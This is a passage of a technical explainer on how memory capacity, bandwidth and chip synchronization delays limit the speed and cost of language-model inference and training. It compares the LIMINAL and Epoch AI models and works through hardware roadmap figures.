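# Memory and low-latency hardware as limits on AI capability: what chip roadmaps imply

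## How a language model uses memory, and why each token takes time

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies run trained models, a process called inference, mostly on specialised processors known as graphics processing units (GPUs). During inference, the processor keeps the model and a record of the text so far in fast memory, and has to fetch much of this data again for each new token. The size of the memory therefore limits how much text the model can use at once. Its speed in producing tokens is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move from memory to the processor.

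The caps on memory and speed might both matter for what AI systems can do. With more memory, a system could consider a whole codebase or legal file at once instead of a selection from it, and with faster generation it could take more reasoning steps in the same hour. Finding out whether it would then do better work requires experiments on models. Chip specifications can't establish that, or how many of the chips will be manufactured.

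According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, ten tokens a second, roughly the pace of human reading, was once fast enough. That is now too slow for models that reason at length before they answer or work through long loops of actions as agents.

### Weights and the KV cache

Weights are the numbers that training adjusted and then fixed. They hold what the model learned and are the same for every user. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, so it takes up 405 gigabytes (GB) at one byte per weight and 810 GB at two. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a survey of the field, describes methods that compress weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy.

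The other large use of memory is the KV cache, which stores keys and values. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention compares the current token with all the earlier ones. The layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. The key is used to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value contains the information passed on to them. A token's key and value do not change as the text grows, so the software computes them once and stores them. Without the cache, the processor would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token.

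The size of the cache follows from the design of the model:

**bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per value**

The 2 counts one key and one value. A head is one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer, and the head size is how many numbers are in a single key or value. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. At one byte per value, each token takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 = 258,048 bytes, about a quarter of a megabyte.

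A user with a long document open might have 64K tokens (65,536) in the cache, which take up 15.75 GiB (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte). Thirty-two such users need 504 GiB, more than the model's own weights. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study of hardware limits led by NVIDIA researchers, gives the same figures and a total of 881 GiB for the whole system, including the weights.

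The size of the cache depends heavily on the number of KV heads. Llama 3 405B has 128 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. If each head had its own set, as in older models, the single user at 64K tokens would need 252 GiB. Patel and Singh calculate that GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, would need 618 GB of cache at 128K tokens against 350 GB of weights, both at two bytes per number. GPT-3 never accepted text nearly that long, but the figure helps explain why designers changed the architecture. Some later models go further and store a compressed cache.

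A model's context is the set of tokens it can consult while it writes the next one. Its working memory is the information it can use as it runs without fetching anything from outside, which is the context, held in the KV cache or an equivalent stored state. A file on a disk is not part of working memory until the system feeds it through the model. The weights are not part of it either, although they take up space that the cache could otherwise use.

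### Prefill and decode

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the processor handles the tokens of the user's prompt in parallel, which is possible because the whole prompt is known from the start. It fetches the weights of a layer, applies them to hundreds or thousands of tokens together, stores the resulting keys and values, and moves to the next layer. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

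Decode produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the processor cannot compute them in parallel, and each needs its own pass through all the layers. An ordinary processor chip holds at most a few hundred megabytes in its own memory, while a large model takes tens or hundreds of gigabytes. By the time a pass reaches the last layer, the weights of later layers have displaced those of the first, so the processor has to fetch the same weights again for the next token. It also has to fetch the KV cache again, because attention compares the new token with every stored key.

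*How fast can an LLM go?* estimates prefill and writing times for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with each parameter (or weight) stored in one byte, on two NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Prefill of one user's 1,024-token prompt should take about 37 milliseconds. Writing a reply of the same length should take about 13 seconds, or about 350 times as long. The GPUs write replies for 64 users at once in those 13 seconds, but prefill of all 64 prompts, one after another, would still take only about 2.3 seconds.

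The reason is that the chip does arithmetic much faster than it fetches data. According to *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), an H100 working with one-byte numbers can perform 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Each token requires a multiplication and an addition per weight, so prefill with a thousand-token prompt requires about two thousand operations per weight, enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Decode for one user requires only two operations per weight, so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all of the time. Engineers therefore call prefill compute-bound and decode memory-bound.

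The two phases suit different machines, and operators often run them on separate servers (Ma and Patterson, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, 2026). Davies and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses ten times as many server nodes for decode as for prefill in its deployment of DeepSeek-V3. Memory therefore limits the speed of most of those nodes.

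### The bandwidth limit

If each pass has to read a certain number of bytes, and the memory delivers only so many bytes a second, the shortest possible time for a pass is a division:

**time per token ≥ (bytes of weights read + bytes of KV cache read) ÷ memory bandwidth**

NVIDIA lists its H200 GPU with 141 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second (TB/s). A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each occupies 70 GB and fits on one such chip. Reading all the weights once, as the chip must to generate each token, takes 70 ÷ 4,800 of a second, or about 15 milliseconds. So a user can receive at most about 69 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

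That figure leaves out the KV cache, which is reasonable for a short conversation. For a Llama model of this size, with 80 layers and 8 KV heads, the cache takes 163,840 bytes per token. At 128K tokens it reaches 21.5 GB, so each pass has to read 91.5 GB and the limit falls to about 52 tokens a second. A long context therefore takes up memory and also slows the generation of every later token.

Real services run well below the calculated speeds. *How fast can an LLM go?* compares its theoretical figures with results from InferenceMAX, a public benchmark of inference systems, and finds that most configurations reach 20 to 50% of what the hardware should allow. Some of the gap is an artefact of comparing the benchmark's average delays with the formula's minimum delays. The rest comes from software overhead, communication between chips and data sheets that list bandwidths systems don't quite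 reach. The formula is still useful as an upper limit on speed, which better software can approach but not exceed.

Changing one of the terms can raise the limit. Four-bit weights halve the bytes and so nearly double the limit for a short context. Using more chips adds their bandwidths together. Eight H200s have a combined 38.4 TB/s, which would cut the 15 milliseconds to 1.8. In practice, chips that share a model have to exchange partial results within every layer before any of them can continue, and this synchronization delay reduces the gain. The limit applies to each pass through the model, so certain techniques get around it by producing more than one token per pass.

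### Batching

An operator can use one pass over 70 GB of weights to serve several users. In batching, the processor fetches each weight once and applies it to the current token of every user in the group. Each user still needs a separate cache, because each has a different text.

Suppose 32 users share the H200 from the example, each with 4,096 tokens of context. A user alone on the machine would have a cache of 0.67 GB and could receive 68 tokens a second. With 32 users, each pass reads 70 GB of weights and 21.5 GB of caches, which takes 19 milliseconds. Each user then receives at most 52 tokens a second, but the machine produces nearly 1,700 in total, so the operator's cost per token falls by a factor of about 25.

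Batching does not speed up any single user's tokens. A user alone on the machine still has to wait for it to read all of the weights, and each additional user adds to the bytes read in each pass. A provider can therefore offer faster tokens at a higher price by running smaller batches, but only up to the speed of a batch of one.

Serving more users at once lowers the cost per token only up to a point. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* works through an example with an older model, LLaMA 2-13B, on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips with 8,192 tokens of context per user. Going from 1 user to 8 raises the total output from 200 to 659 tokens a second, but going to 240 users raises it only to 964, because by then almost all of the data read from memory is cache. Each of those 240 users would get four tokens a second, and together they would need 1.6 terabytes of memory on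 a machine that has 128 GiB. With a cache one fifth the size, the same calculation gives a total of 4,529 tokens a second for 240 users, so a smaller cache increases speed, lowers cost and lets more users fit in memory.

Above a certain batch size, the arithmetic on the weights takes longer than reading them from memory. *All About Transformer Inference* puts this crossover at 240 tokens in a batch for the TPU v5e. For the H100 it works out to 295, half of the chip's 590 operations per byte. Attention never reaches this crossover in decode, because its arithmetic and its reading both grow with each added cache, so the ratio between them stays the same at any batch size.

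### Mixture-of-experts models

Another way to shorten the pass is to use only some of the weights for each token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest block of weights in most of its layers with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small router network picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each such layer and uses eight of them per token, plus one more that every token uses. About 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active for any one token.

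All 671 billion weights still have to be in memory, since the next token may need any of them, but reading only the active ones saves bandwidth. On eight H200s, at one byte per weight, reading the active weights would take just under a millisecond, compared with 17.5 milliseconds for all of them. The lower figure assumes that the chosen experts are spread evenly across the eight chips. If several of them share a chip, the other chips have to wait for it.

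Batching reduces this advantage because different users' tokens use different experts. If each token picked its eight at random, 32 tokens would use about 163 of the 256 experts in a layer, and 128 tokens would use about 252. A busy server therefore reads almost the whole model on every pass. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of technical notes on inference speed, treats the full set of weights as the minimum read on each pass, "no matter how small the batch". That is close to right for a busy server but too strict for a single user, whose tokens use only the active part. Davies and colleagues also count every weight in every pass, so their calculated speeds for DeepSeek-V3 probably understate what a user could get with sole use of the machine.

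Mixture-of-experts models widen the gap between fast and cheap service. A dense model uses all of its weights for every token, so it reads them in full whether it serves one user or fifty. A mixture-of-experts model can be much faster for a single user, but it loses most of that speed advantage when the operator fills the batch to lower the price.

### The memory hierarchy

Computers have long combined several kinds of memory because the faster kinds hold less. Four kinds matter for inference.

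SRAM sits on the processor chip itself. It is the fastest type of memory, but each bit takes several transistors, so it uses far more chip area than the alternatives. DRAM stores a bit with one transistor and a capacitor, which makes it dense and cheap, and it comes on separate chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of DRAM chips right beside the processor, connected to it through a very wide interface. HBM4, the generation introduced in 2026, has 2,048 data pins per stack. Ordinary DRAM sits further away on the circuit board and has a much narrower connection. Flash, the memory in solid-state drives, holds the most and keeps its contents without power.

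The table gives a current example of each. NVIDIA publishes the figures for the Groq 3 LPU (an inference chip built around SRAM), the Rubin GPU's memory, and the Vera CPU's memory capacity. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives the bandwidth of the Vera CPU's memory. Ma and Patterson supply ballpark values for the flash figures and for every latency except SRAM's, which is a textbook order of magnitude rather than a measurement of the Groq chip. The last column is capacity divided by bandwidth.

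| Memory | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Latency of one read | Time to read all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Groq 3 LPU, one chip | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | a few nanoseconds | 3.3 microseconds |
| HBM4 | Rubin, one GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 10–100 nanoseconds | 15 milliseconds |
| Ordinary DRAM (LPDDR5X) | Vera, one CPU | 1,500 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 10–100 nanoseconds | 1.25 seconds |
| Flash | one card | 4,096 GB | 0.004 TB/s | tens of microseconds | 17 minutes |

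Older descriptions of Rubin list a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s, which was NVIDIA's original target. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* relays an account that memory suppliers had trouble reaching it.

Memory latency matters less than bandwidth in the decode phase, because the weights a processor will need are known well in advance. The processor can request them early, so they arrive in a steady stream. To keep Rubin's memory fully occupied with a delay of 100 nanoseconds, it needs requests for about 2 megabytes under way at any moment. Davies and colleagues assume near-perfect prefetching in their calculations, so their results depend on the memory's bandwidth rather than its latency.

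Low bandwidth makes decoding from flash slow. A 70-billion-parameter model running directly from a single flash card at 4 GB a second would take 17.5 seconds to produce each token. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so it is poorly suited to the KV cache, which decode adds to with every token. Ma and Patterson therefore see a role for faster forms of flash in holding weights and reference material that changes slowly, with DRAM still necessary for the rest.

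SRAM's problem is capacity. Llama 3 405B at one byte per weight would need 810 Groq 3 chips to hold its weights alone, and NVIDIA puts 256 in a rack. According to Patel and Singh, serving a 70-billion-parameter model took about 576 of Groq's first-generation chips, which had 230 MB each. Ma and Patterson judge SRAM-only designs to be insufficient, and note that both Groq and Cerebras, which builds a single processor out of an entire silicon wafer, later had to add external DRAM. The current Groq rack has 12 TB of DRAM and 128 GB of SRAM, and NVIDIA intends it to work with Rubin GPUs.

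Most inference now depends on HBM, which is a compromise between capacity and speed. If an operator fills a GPU's HBM with weights and caches and every pass reads all of it, the time in the last column of the table's HBM row is also the shortest possible time per token. Epoch AI calculates that time as 24 milliseconds for the H100, or 42 tokens a second. For the H200 it is 29 milliseconds, because NVIDIA increased the memory proportionally more than the bandwidth, and for Rubin it is 15. A chip that gained only capacity could hold a longer context, but each token would take longer once that context was full.

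## Calculations of how fast a model could run

The bandwidth limit treats a group of chips as one large chip, so it leaves out the synchronization delay, which matters more as memory gets faster. Two models from 2025 include this delay. Davies and colleagues built LIMINAL to find out how fast current and future hardware could serve a single user. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI built the other to find out how much extra a provider has to pay for speed.

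For Llama 3 405B on 128 chips with the same memory, the two sets of assumptions give speeds that differ by a factor of about eight. Nearly all of the difference comes from their different assumptions about how long the chips wait for one another.

### How LIMINAL works

Davies and colleagues split every layer across all the chips, an arrangement called tensor parallelism. Each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and multiplies it by the numbers that represent the current token, which yields a partial sum. Before the next multiplication can start, the chips have to add up their partial sums and send the total to every chip, an operation called an all-reduce.

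The time per token is then:

**time per token = the larger of compute time and memory time + exposed delay**

**exposed delay = synchronizations per layer × layers × time for each synchronization**

A chip can multiply one block of weights while it fetches the next, so the calculation includes only the longer of compute time and memory time. Davies and colleagues add the full synchronization delay to this, because a chip cannot begin the next step until it has the total summed across chips.

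One calculation gives 743 tokens a second for Llama 3 405B on 128 chips with HBM3 memory, for one user with a context of 128K tokens. A few lines of arithmetic come close to that figure.

Compute time is negligible. Each token takes about 0.8 trillion operations on the weights and another 1.1 trillion on the stored keys and values. At the arithmetic speed of an H100, 128 chips would finish these in under 10 microseconds. Davies and colleagues find that with small batches the chips use at most 1% of their matrix-arithmetic capacity.

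Reading from memory takes much longer. The weights and the cache total about 436 GB, and 128 chips at 4 TB/s each read 512 TB/s together, so one pass takes 0.85 milliseconds.

The chips also synchronize three times in each of the 126 layers. Each synchronization takes 1.5 microseconds, so together they add 0.57 milliseconds. The total is 1.42 milliseconds per token, or about 700 tokens a second.

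The remaining 5% seems to come from the units. If the paper uses binary terabytes (2⁴⁰ bytes, about 10% larger), the formula gives 745. *Serving Intelligence*, an undated set of slides by LIMINAL co-author Sankaralingam, lists 80 tokens a second for the same model on eight chips, and the formula also reproduces that figure with binary units.

Synchronization takes up less than 1% of the time per token on eight chips, because each chip has so much to read, but 40% on 128 chips. The share is higher still for smaller models. With a short context, reading the weights of Llama 3 70B on the 128 chips takes only about 0.12 milliseconds, but synchronization across its 80 layers takes 0.36 milliseconds. Davies and colleagues put its speed at 2,059 tokens a second, and eliminating the time spent reading memory would raise that by only about a third.

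### Faster memory and shorter delays

The table applies the same formula to four of the memory types that Davies and colleagues compare. 3D-stacked DRAM sits directly on top of the processor instead of beside it, which leaves room for many more connections. All the speeds are hand calculations, in decimal units, for Llama 3 405B with one user and 128K tokens of context on 128 chips.

| Memory | Bandwidth per chip | Time to read 436 GB | Tokens a second at 10 µs per synchronization | At 1.5 µs | At 0.2 µs |
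|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 4 TB/s | 0.85 ms | 220 | 700 | 1,100 |
| HBM4 | 18 TB/s | 0.19 ms | 250 | 1,300 | 3,800 |
| 3D-stacked DRAM | 30 TB/s | 0.11 ms | 260 | 1,500 | 5,300 |
| SRAM | 117 TB/s | 0.03 ms | 260 | 1,700 | 9,600 |

At 1.5 microseconds, moving from HBM3 to HBM4 multiplies the bandwidth by 4.5 but doesn't quite double the speed. Moving to 3D-stacked DRAM increases the speed by only another 11%. Even unlimited bandwidth would leave the 0.57 milliseconds of waiting, which caps the speed at about 1,760 tokens a second.

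Shortening the delay alone doesn't help much either. With HBM3, cutting it from 1.5 to 0.2 microseconds raises the speed by about half. But if the same machine also gets HBM4, it becomes more than five times as fast. The two improvements together raise the speed more than their separate gains would suggest, because each removes time that the other doesn't. Chip designers who invest only in memory will therefore see diminishing returns. Davies and colleagues find that doubling or quadrupling HBM3's bandwidth brings very large gains, but that further increases bring less and less.

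The SRAM row is hypothetical because 128 chips at 512 MB each hold only about 65 GB in total. The model needs many more chips, which would take longer to synchronize.

The synchronization delay also affects how many chips are worth using. Davies and colleagues assume that eight chips can synchronize in 0.2 microseconds, but each chip must read sixteen times as much as it would in a group of 128. With HBM3, eight chips take nearly 14 milliseconds per token, so 128 chips are faster unless each synchronization takes them more than about 34 microseconds. That break-even point falls to about 5 microseconds with 3D-stacked DRAM and 1.4 microseconds with SRAM bandwidth. As memory improves, an operator who can't also speed up the connections does better with fewer chips.

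Davies and colleagues also model a wafer-scale processor with circuits for fast synchronization. It runs a small model with a short context at high speed, with more than ten times the energy efficiency of HBM3. But when users accept slow service, SRAM-only and wafer-scale machines are nearly ten times less cost-effective than the alternatives, because their small memories hold caches for few users.

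The paper is inconsistent about how these machines handle long contexts. It says that SRAM-only and wafer-scale designs cannot serve even small models at 128K tokens, but later lists both among the technologies that can sustain 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second at that length. Those speeds may assume much larger systems. Davies and colleagues in any case prefer DRAM, which offers both capacity and bandwidth and suits more kinds of model.

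### Whether chips can synchronize that fast

The results depend heavily on the 1.5-microsecond delay. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) includes a critique of a later version of the LIMINAL paper. A language model wrote the critique to demonstrate automated reviewing. According to the critique, the later version lowers the delay for 128 chips to 1 microsecond and calls this achievable. The estimate starts from a 250-nanosecond delay that Broadcom announced for a network switch, adds 150 nanoseconds for signals to cross the chip, and assumes that the switch adds up the partial sums as they pass through.

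According to the critique, NVIDIA's standard communication software takes about 10 microseconds for the same operation. At that delay, the 128 HBM3 chips would deliver about 220 tokens a second instead of 700, and HBM4 would raise the speed only to 250. With today's software, better memory would therefore do little for a single user on a machine of this size. Epoch AI says one of the software's communication methods takes 30 microseconds on a server with eight H100s, even when the GPUs are adding up a single byte.

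LIMINAL is also too pessimistic in assuming that memory sits idle during a synchronization. The weights a chip will need next are known in advance, so it could keep fetching them into its own SRAM. In 1.5 microseconds, a chip with 4 TB/s of bandwidth reads 6 MB, a small part of what a modern processor can store. If reading and synchronizing overlapped completely, the 128 HBM3 chips would take 0.85 milliseconds per token and reach about 1,170 tokens a second. Epoch AI mentions this possibility but leaves it out for simplicity.

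The tests of LIMINAL against real machines cover a much narrower range than its predictions. According to the critique, the tests used five models on one server with eight H100s, with contexts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and batches of 1 to 128 users. The predictions extend to models with a trillion weights, 128 chips and contexts sixteen times as long. The paper's abstract gives a mean error of 7.6% in the tests, while the critique gives 14.3%. Either error would be small for such a simple formula, but neither applies to 128 chips, where synchronization affects the result most. The formula also needed some fitted values to match the measurements, including 4 microseconds for each kernel launch, when the GPU starts a new piece of work.

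Published results suggest that real systems fall short of calculated speeds even on eight chips. NVIDIA reported 108 tokens a second per user for Llama 3.1 405B on eight H200s. That was with speculative decoding, which produces more than one token per pass and, according to NVIDIA, makes the model up to 1.9 times faster. Without it the speed might have been about 57 tokens a second, compared with the 94 that LIMINAL's formula gives for those chips and a short context. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, a study of models that serve one user at a time in machines such as robots, likewise finds that bandwidth alone doesn't explain the delay and that kernel launches limit how much a faster GPU helps.

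### One die or one GPU

The critique Sankaralingam published also objects to the HBM3 baseline. The LIMINAL paper bases its chip on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU and gives it 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, but the B200, a Blackwell product, has 8 TB/s. If the baseline is too slow, every improvement over it looks larger than it is.

The objection does not account for the B200's two pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package. Davies and colleagues state that they model a single die, which would have half of the B200's 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, or 4 TB/s. The memory sizes fit as well. The slides give 42 tokens a second for each user when the modelled machine's memory is full, which implies about 95 GB per chip, or roughly half of what a B200 holds.

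Even if the objection were right, the result would not change very much. With 8 TB/s on each of the 128 chips, memory time would fall to 0.43 milliseconds, synchronization would stay at 0.57 milliseconds, and the speed would rise from 700 to about 1,000.

LIMINAL counts each die as a chip, so its 128 chips correspond to 64 B200s. That is fewer than the 72 that NVIDIA connects in a single rack, which makes the system less unusual than it may first appear. The slides label the chips as GPUs, so a reader could think the system has twice as much hardware as it does.

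The HBM4 entry, by contrast, overstates the bandwidth. Davies and colleagues assume 18 TB/s per chip. NVIDIA originally announced its HBM4 GPU, Rubin, with 22 TB/s, but Rubin also has two dies, so even at that figure each die gets only 11 TB/s. If each die is consistently counted as a chip, the HBM4 assumption is at least 1.6 times what the hardware provides. With 128 Rubin dies at 11 TB/s each and a synchronization time of 1.5 microseconds, the calculation gives about 1,140 tokens a second instead of 1,300. An operator could make up the difference by using 128 complete Rubin GPUs, if all 256 dies could still synchronize in the same time.

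### From 1,000 to 5,000 tokens a second

In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, Davies and colleagues concluded that current and forthcoming technology could sustain 1,000 to 2,500 tokens a second on leading models, and that reaching 10,000 would require new algorithms as well as new hardware. Sankaralingam was more optimistic in later slides, describing 5,000 tokens a second as easily within reach of established technology and new algorithms as necessary only for speeds of 50,000 to 100,000.

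The hardware in the slides is still 128 chips with HBM3. The main changes are the choice of models and how the calculation treats them. Llama 3 405B stays at 780 tokens a second, and Llama 3 70B at 2,100. The only model in the table that reaches 5,000 is GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that uses about 5 billion of its 116 billion weights for each token.

For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives about 660 tokens a second if every pass reads all the weights, as in the first version, while the slides give 2,400. The slides list the weights each model uses per token in a separate column, with 61 billion for DeepSeek-V3, and reading only those would raise the formula's result to about 2,500. The later calculation therefore seems to count only the experts a token uses. That assumption is right for someone with sole use of the machine, and it removes the understatement in the earlier figures. It also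 means the increase from 660 to 2,400 reflects no progress in chips.

Reading the weights of GPT-OSS-120B takes almost no time. The model has 36 layers, so three synchronizations per layer at 1.5 microseconds each take 0.16 of the 0.2 milliseconds per token. Fewer layers, fewer synchronizations per layer or faster links would speed up such a model for a lone user, but faster memory would make hardly any difference.

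According to the critique Sankaralingam published, the later version of the paper gives a range of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second for 3D-stacked DRAM, if synchronization takes less than a microsecond. For Llama 3 405B with that memory, the formula gives only 5,300, even at 0.2 microseconds. The higher range must therefore apply to models that require less data to be read from memory per token or have fewer layers. A tokens-per-second figure for hardware means little without the name of the model, because the slides' figures for different models on identical chips differ by a factor of more than six.

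The revised abstract still states that hardware alone cannot achieve large gains beyond 10,000 tokens a second, because decode has to proceed one token and one layer at a time. At that speed, a model with 126 layers would have to synchronize three times per layer, with less than a microsecond for each layer.

### The price of speed

Epoch AI's model includes cost. It divides the time for each pass into arithmetic, memory reads, data transfer between GPUs, and delays that don't depend on the amount of data. Some of these can overlap, as memory reads and arithmetic do, so the total is less than their sum. A program tries different batch sizes, numbers of GPUs and ways of dividing the model, and keeps the combinations for which no alternative is both faster and cheaper. These form the cost-speed frontier, which is the lowest cost per token at each speed.

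Erdil starts from a puzzle that Jacob Steinhardt described in 2022. If GPUs could exchange data without any fixed delay, a provider could spread each matrix multiplication over eight times as many GPUs and finish it in a quarter of the time, while only doubling the cost per token. The provider could do this repeatedly, so it is not obvious why companies don't sell far faster service.

A simplified version of the model gives the answer. For a short context, with N as the number of GPUs, the time per token is:

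**layers × synchronizations per layer × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (N × bandwidth)**

Adding GPUs reduces the time spent reading from memory but makes each synchronization longer. In this version the GPUs pass their partial sums around a ring, and each step from one GPU to the next takes about a microsecond. This takes two trips around the ring, one to add up the sums and one to distribute the total. The square root appears because the best way to divide a large matrix is along both dimensions, so each ring contains only about √N of the N GPUs.

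This example assumes that Llama 3 70B runs on H100s at two bytes per weight, with four synchronizations in each of its 80 layers. For each token, eight GPUs need 5.2 milliseconds to read their share of the weights and 1.2 milliseconds to synchronize, which allows 156 tokens a second. Speed peaks at about 236 tokens a second with 26 GPUs. With 128 GPUs it falls to 144, lower than with eight, because they spend 6.6 milliseconds per token synchronizing. Adding GPUs beyond the peak therefore raises the provider's costs and slows the service.

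The fastest service for this model that Epoch AI found on NVIDIA hardware in 2024 ran at about 150 tokens a second. This was within a factor of two of the calculated maximum, and the same was true for the smaller Llama 3 8B. The agreement suggests that fixed delays of roughly this size were limiting speed, though two models provide only weak confirmation.

As a rule of thumb, the formula implies that speed rises with about the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes a model only about 26% faster, and doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. Speed also falls with roughly the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. Larger models are slower because they have more bytes to read and usually more layers to synchronize.

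The cube-root relationship applies when the provider chooses the best number of GPUs for each memory bandwidth. That number is smaller with faster memory, because each GPU finishes its reading sooner and splitting the work further saves less time. With a fixed group of chips, however, doubling the bandwidth nearly doubles the speed if memory reads take up most of the time.

Halving the delay for each step between GPUs would help more, making Llama 3 70B over 50% faster in this version of the model. Changing the architecture can have the same effect. Google's PaLM models run the two main parts of a layer, attention and the block that follows it, in parallel, which can reduce synchronizations from four per layer to two. This helps little in training, but Epoch AI considers it significant for inference.

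The delay of the links between GPUs matters much more than their bandwidth. Sending the data takes longer than the fixed delay only when GPUs exchange more than about 10 MB, which for a typical large model requires a batch of at least 500 users on each GPU. A service designed for speed would use smaller batches.

#### What a faster token costs

In the simplified model, the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. This is because, at the number of GPUs that maximizes speed, each GPU spends only about a third of its time reading from memory and the rest synchronizing.

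The figure holds only if the provider has enough users to fill every batch, which on an H100 means nearly 300 at once. Their contexts must also be short, because the simplified formula ignores the KV cache.

According to Sankaralingam's slides, 128 chips running Llama 3 405B can generate 780 tokens a second for one user, or 42 a second for each of about 380 users, for a total of 16,000. The machine costs about the same to run either way, so each token costs around 20 times as much when the machine serves only one user. For DeepSeek-V3, each token costs almost 50 times as much.

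Most of the saving from serving users together comes from the first few users, at least when contexts are short. Davies and colleagues calculate that on 128 chips, a lone user of Llama 3 70B with 4,096 tokens of context gets 2,059 tokens a second. When more users share the chips and each gets 1,913 tokens a second, the machine produces nearly 30 times as many tokens for the same energy, which is consistent with a batch of 32. The chips read the weights and synchronize once per pass for all users, and the extra caches add only about 0.04 milliseconds.

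Long contexts remove much of this advantage. For Llama 3 405B at 128K tokens, the weights and the caches for 32 users total nearly 1,500 GB. Each pass then takes about 3.5 milliseconds, so each user's speed falls from 700 to about 290 tokens per second. Total output still rises, but by a factor of 13 instead of 30. A customer who wants both a long context and fast output has to pay for a large share of a machine.

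### Why the two models disagree

For Llama 3 405B on 128 chips with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth each, Epoch AI's simplified formula gives about 21 microseconds per synchronization. With four synchronizations per layer, the chips spend 10.4 milliseconds per token waiting, and the user gets about 89 tokens a second, compared with 700 using LIMINAL's inputs. Under the formula, speed peaks at around 124 tokens a second with only about 36 chips.

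The comparison is a little unfair to Epoch AI, which offers the formula only for groups that are not too large. For larger groups, engineers would arrange the GPUs as a tree instead of a ring so that the delay grows more slowly. Epoch AI's complete model also uses more detailed delays from NVIDIA's software. Still, the one-microsecond step time comes from measurements on existing machines, while Davies and colleagues chose their much lower value to represent what good engineering could achieve.

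Epoch AI's model explains the speeds and prices that customers saw in 2024 and 2025, while LIMINAL estimates a ceiling for machines that engineers have yet to build or tune. LIMINAL's 700 tokens a second is therefore not a forecast for services on current GPUs, and Epoch AI's cube root may not hold for later generations of links. If the delay falls by a factor of ten, memory bandwidth becomes the main limit again, and better memory will increase speed by more than the cube root predicts.

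NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick* reports a speed of more than 1,000 tokens a second per user for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, on eight Blackwell GPUs. Speculative decoding and other software changes, including merging kernels to save launches, made it four times as fast as NVIDIA's earlier result on the same kind of GPU. The slides give a calculated speed of 1,300 tokens a second per user for the same model on eight chips with half the bandwidth each and without speculative decoding, so even this heavily tuned system stayed well below LIMINAL's limit.

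### The same limit in training

Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph applied similar reasoning to training in 2024, in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the weights, and apply the changes before the next step begins. A company that wants to finish a larger run in the same few months can add chips, but every step still has to pass through all the layers in order, forwards and then backwards, with a delay at each layer.

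"Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training" estimates that, for a three-month training run, data movement would start to significantly reduce chip utilization at around 10²⁸ operations. That was about a hundred times the largest run at the time, and companies would have reached it in about three years at the growth rate then. Above roughly 10³¹ operations, a run would be infeasible even if the company left most of its chips idle most of the time.

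Both thresholds depend on assumptions about batch size and model shape. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but past a certain size, adding more text to each batch improves the model less. Models with fewer, wider layers would have fewer delays per step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph noted that either change, if it worked, could allow much larger runs.

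## Records of memory speed, size, price and supply

How fast models can run in the coming years depends partly on how quickly chipmakers improve memory. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared the peak arithmetic speed of server chips over about 20 years with the bandwidth of DRAM and of the links between chips. Their baseline was the kind of machine on which Yann LeCun trained an early neural network in 1998. Every two years, arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 3, DRAM bandwidth by 1.6 and link bandwidth by 1.4. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed grew by a factor of about 60,000, DRAM bandwidth by about 100 and link bandwidth by about 30.

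Engineers call this divergence the memory wall. The term dates from 1995, when William Wulf and Sally McKee pointed out that processors and DRAM were both improving exponentially but at different rates, so the gap between them would grow exponentially too.

Gholami and colleagues plotted successive products and fitted a linear regression to each group. The peak speeds they plotted are for different number formats. AI chips have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and smaller ones, and they credit the move to 16 bits with raising arithmetic speed more than tenfold. Smaller numbers also take up fewer bytes, so a chip can read more of them with the same bandwidth. For a language model, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has therefore grown less than the factors of 60,000 and 100 suggest.

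### Accelerators since 2020

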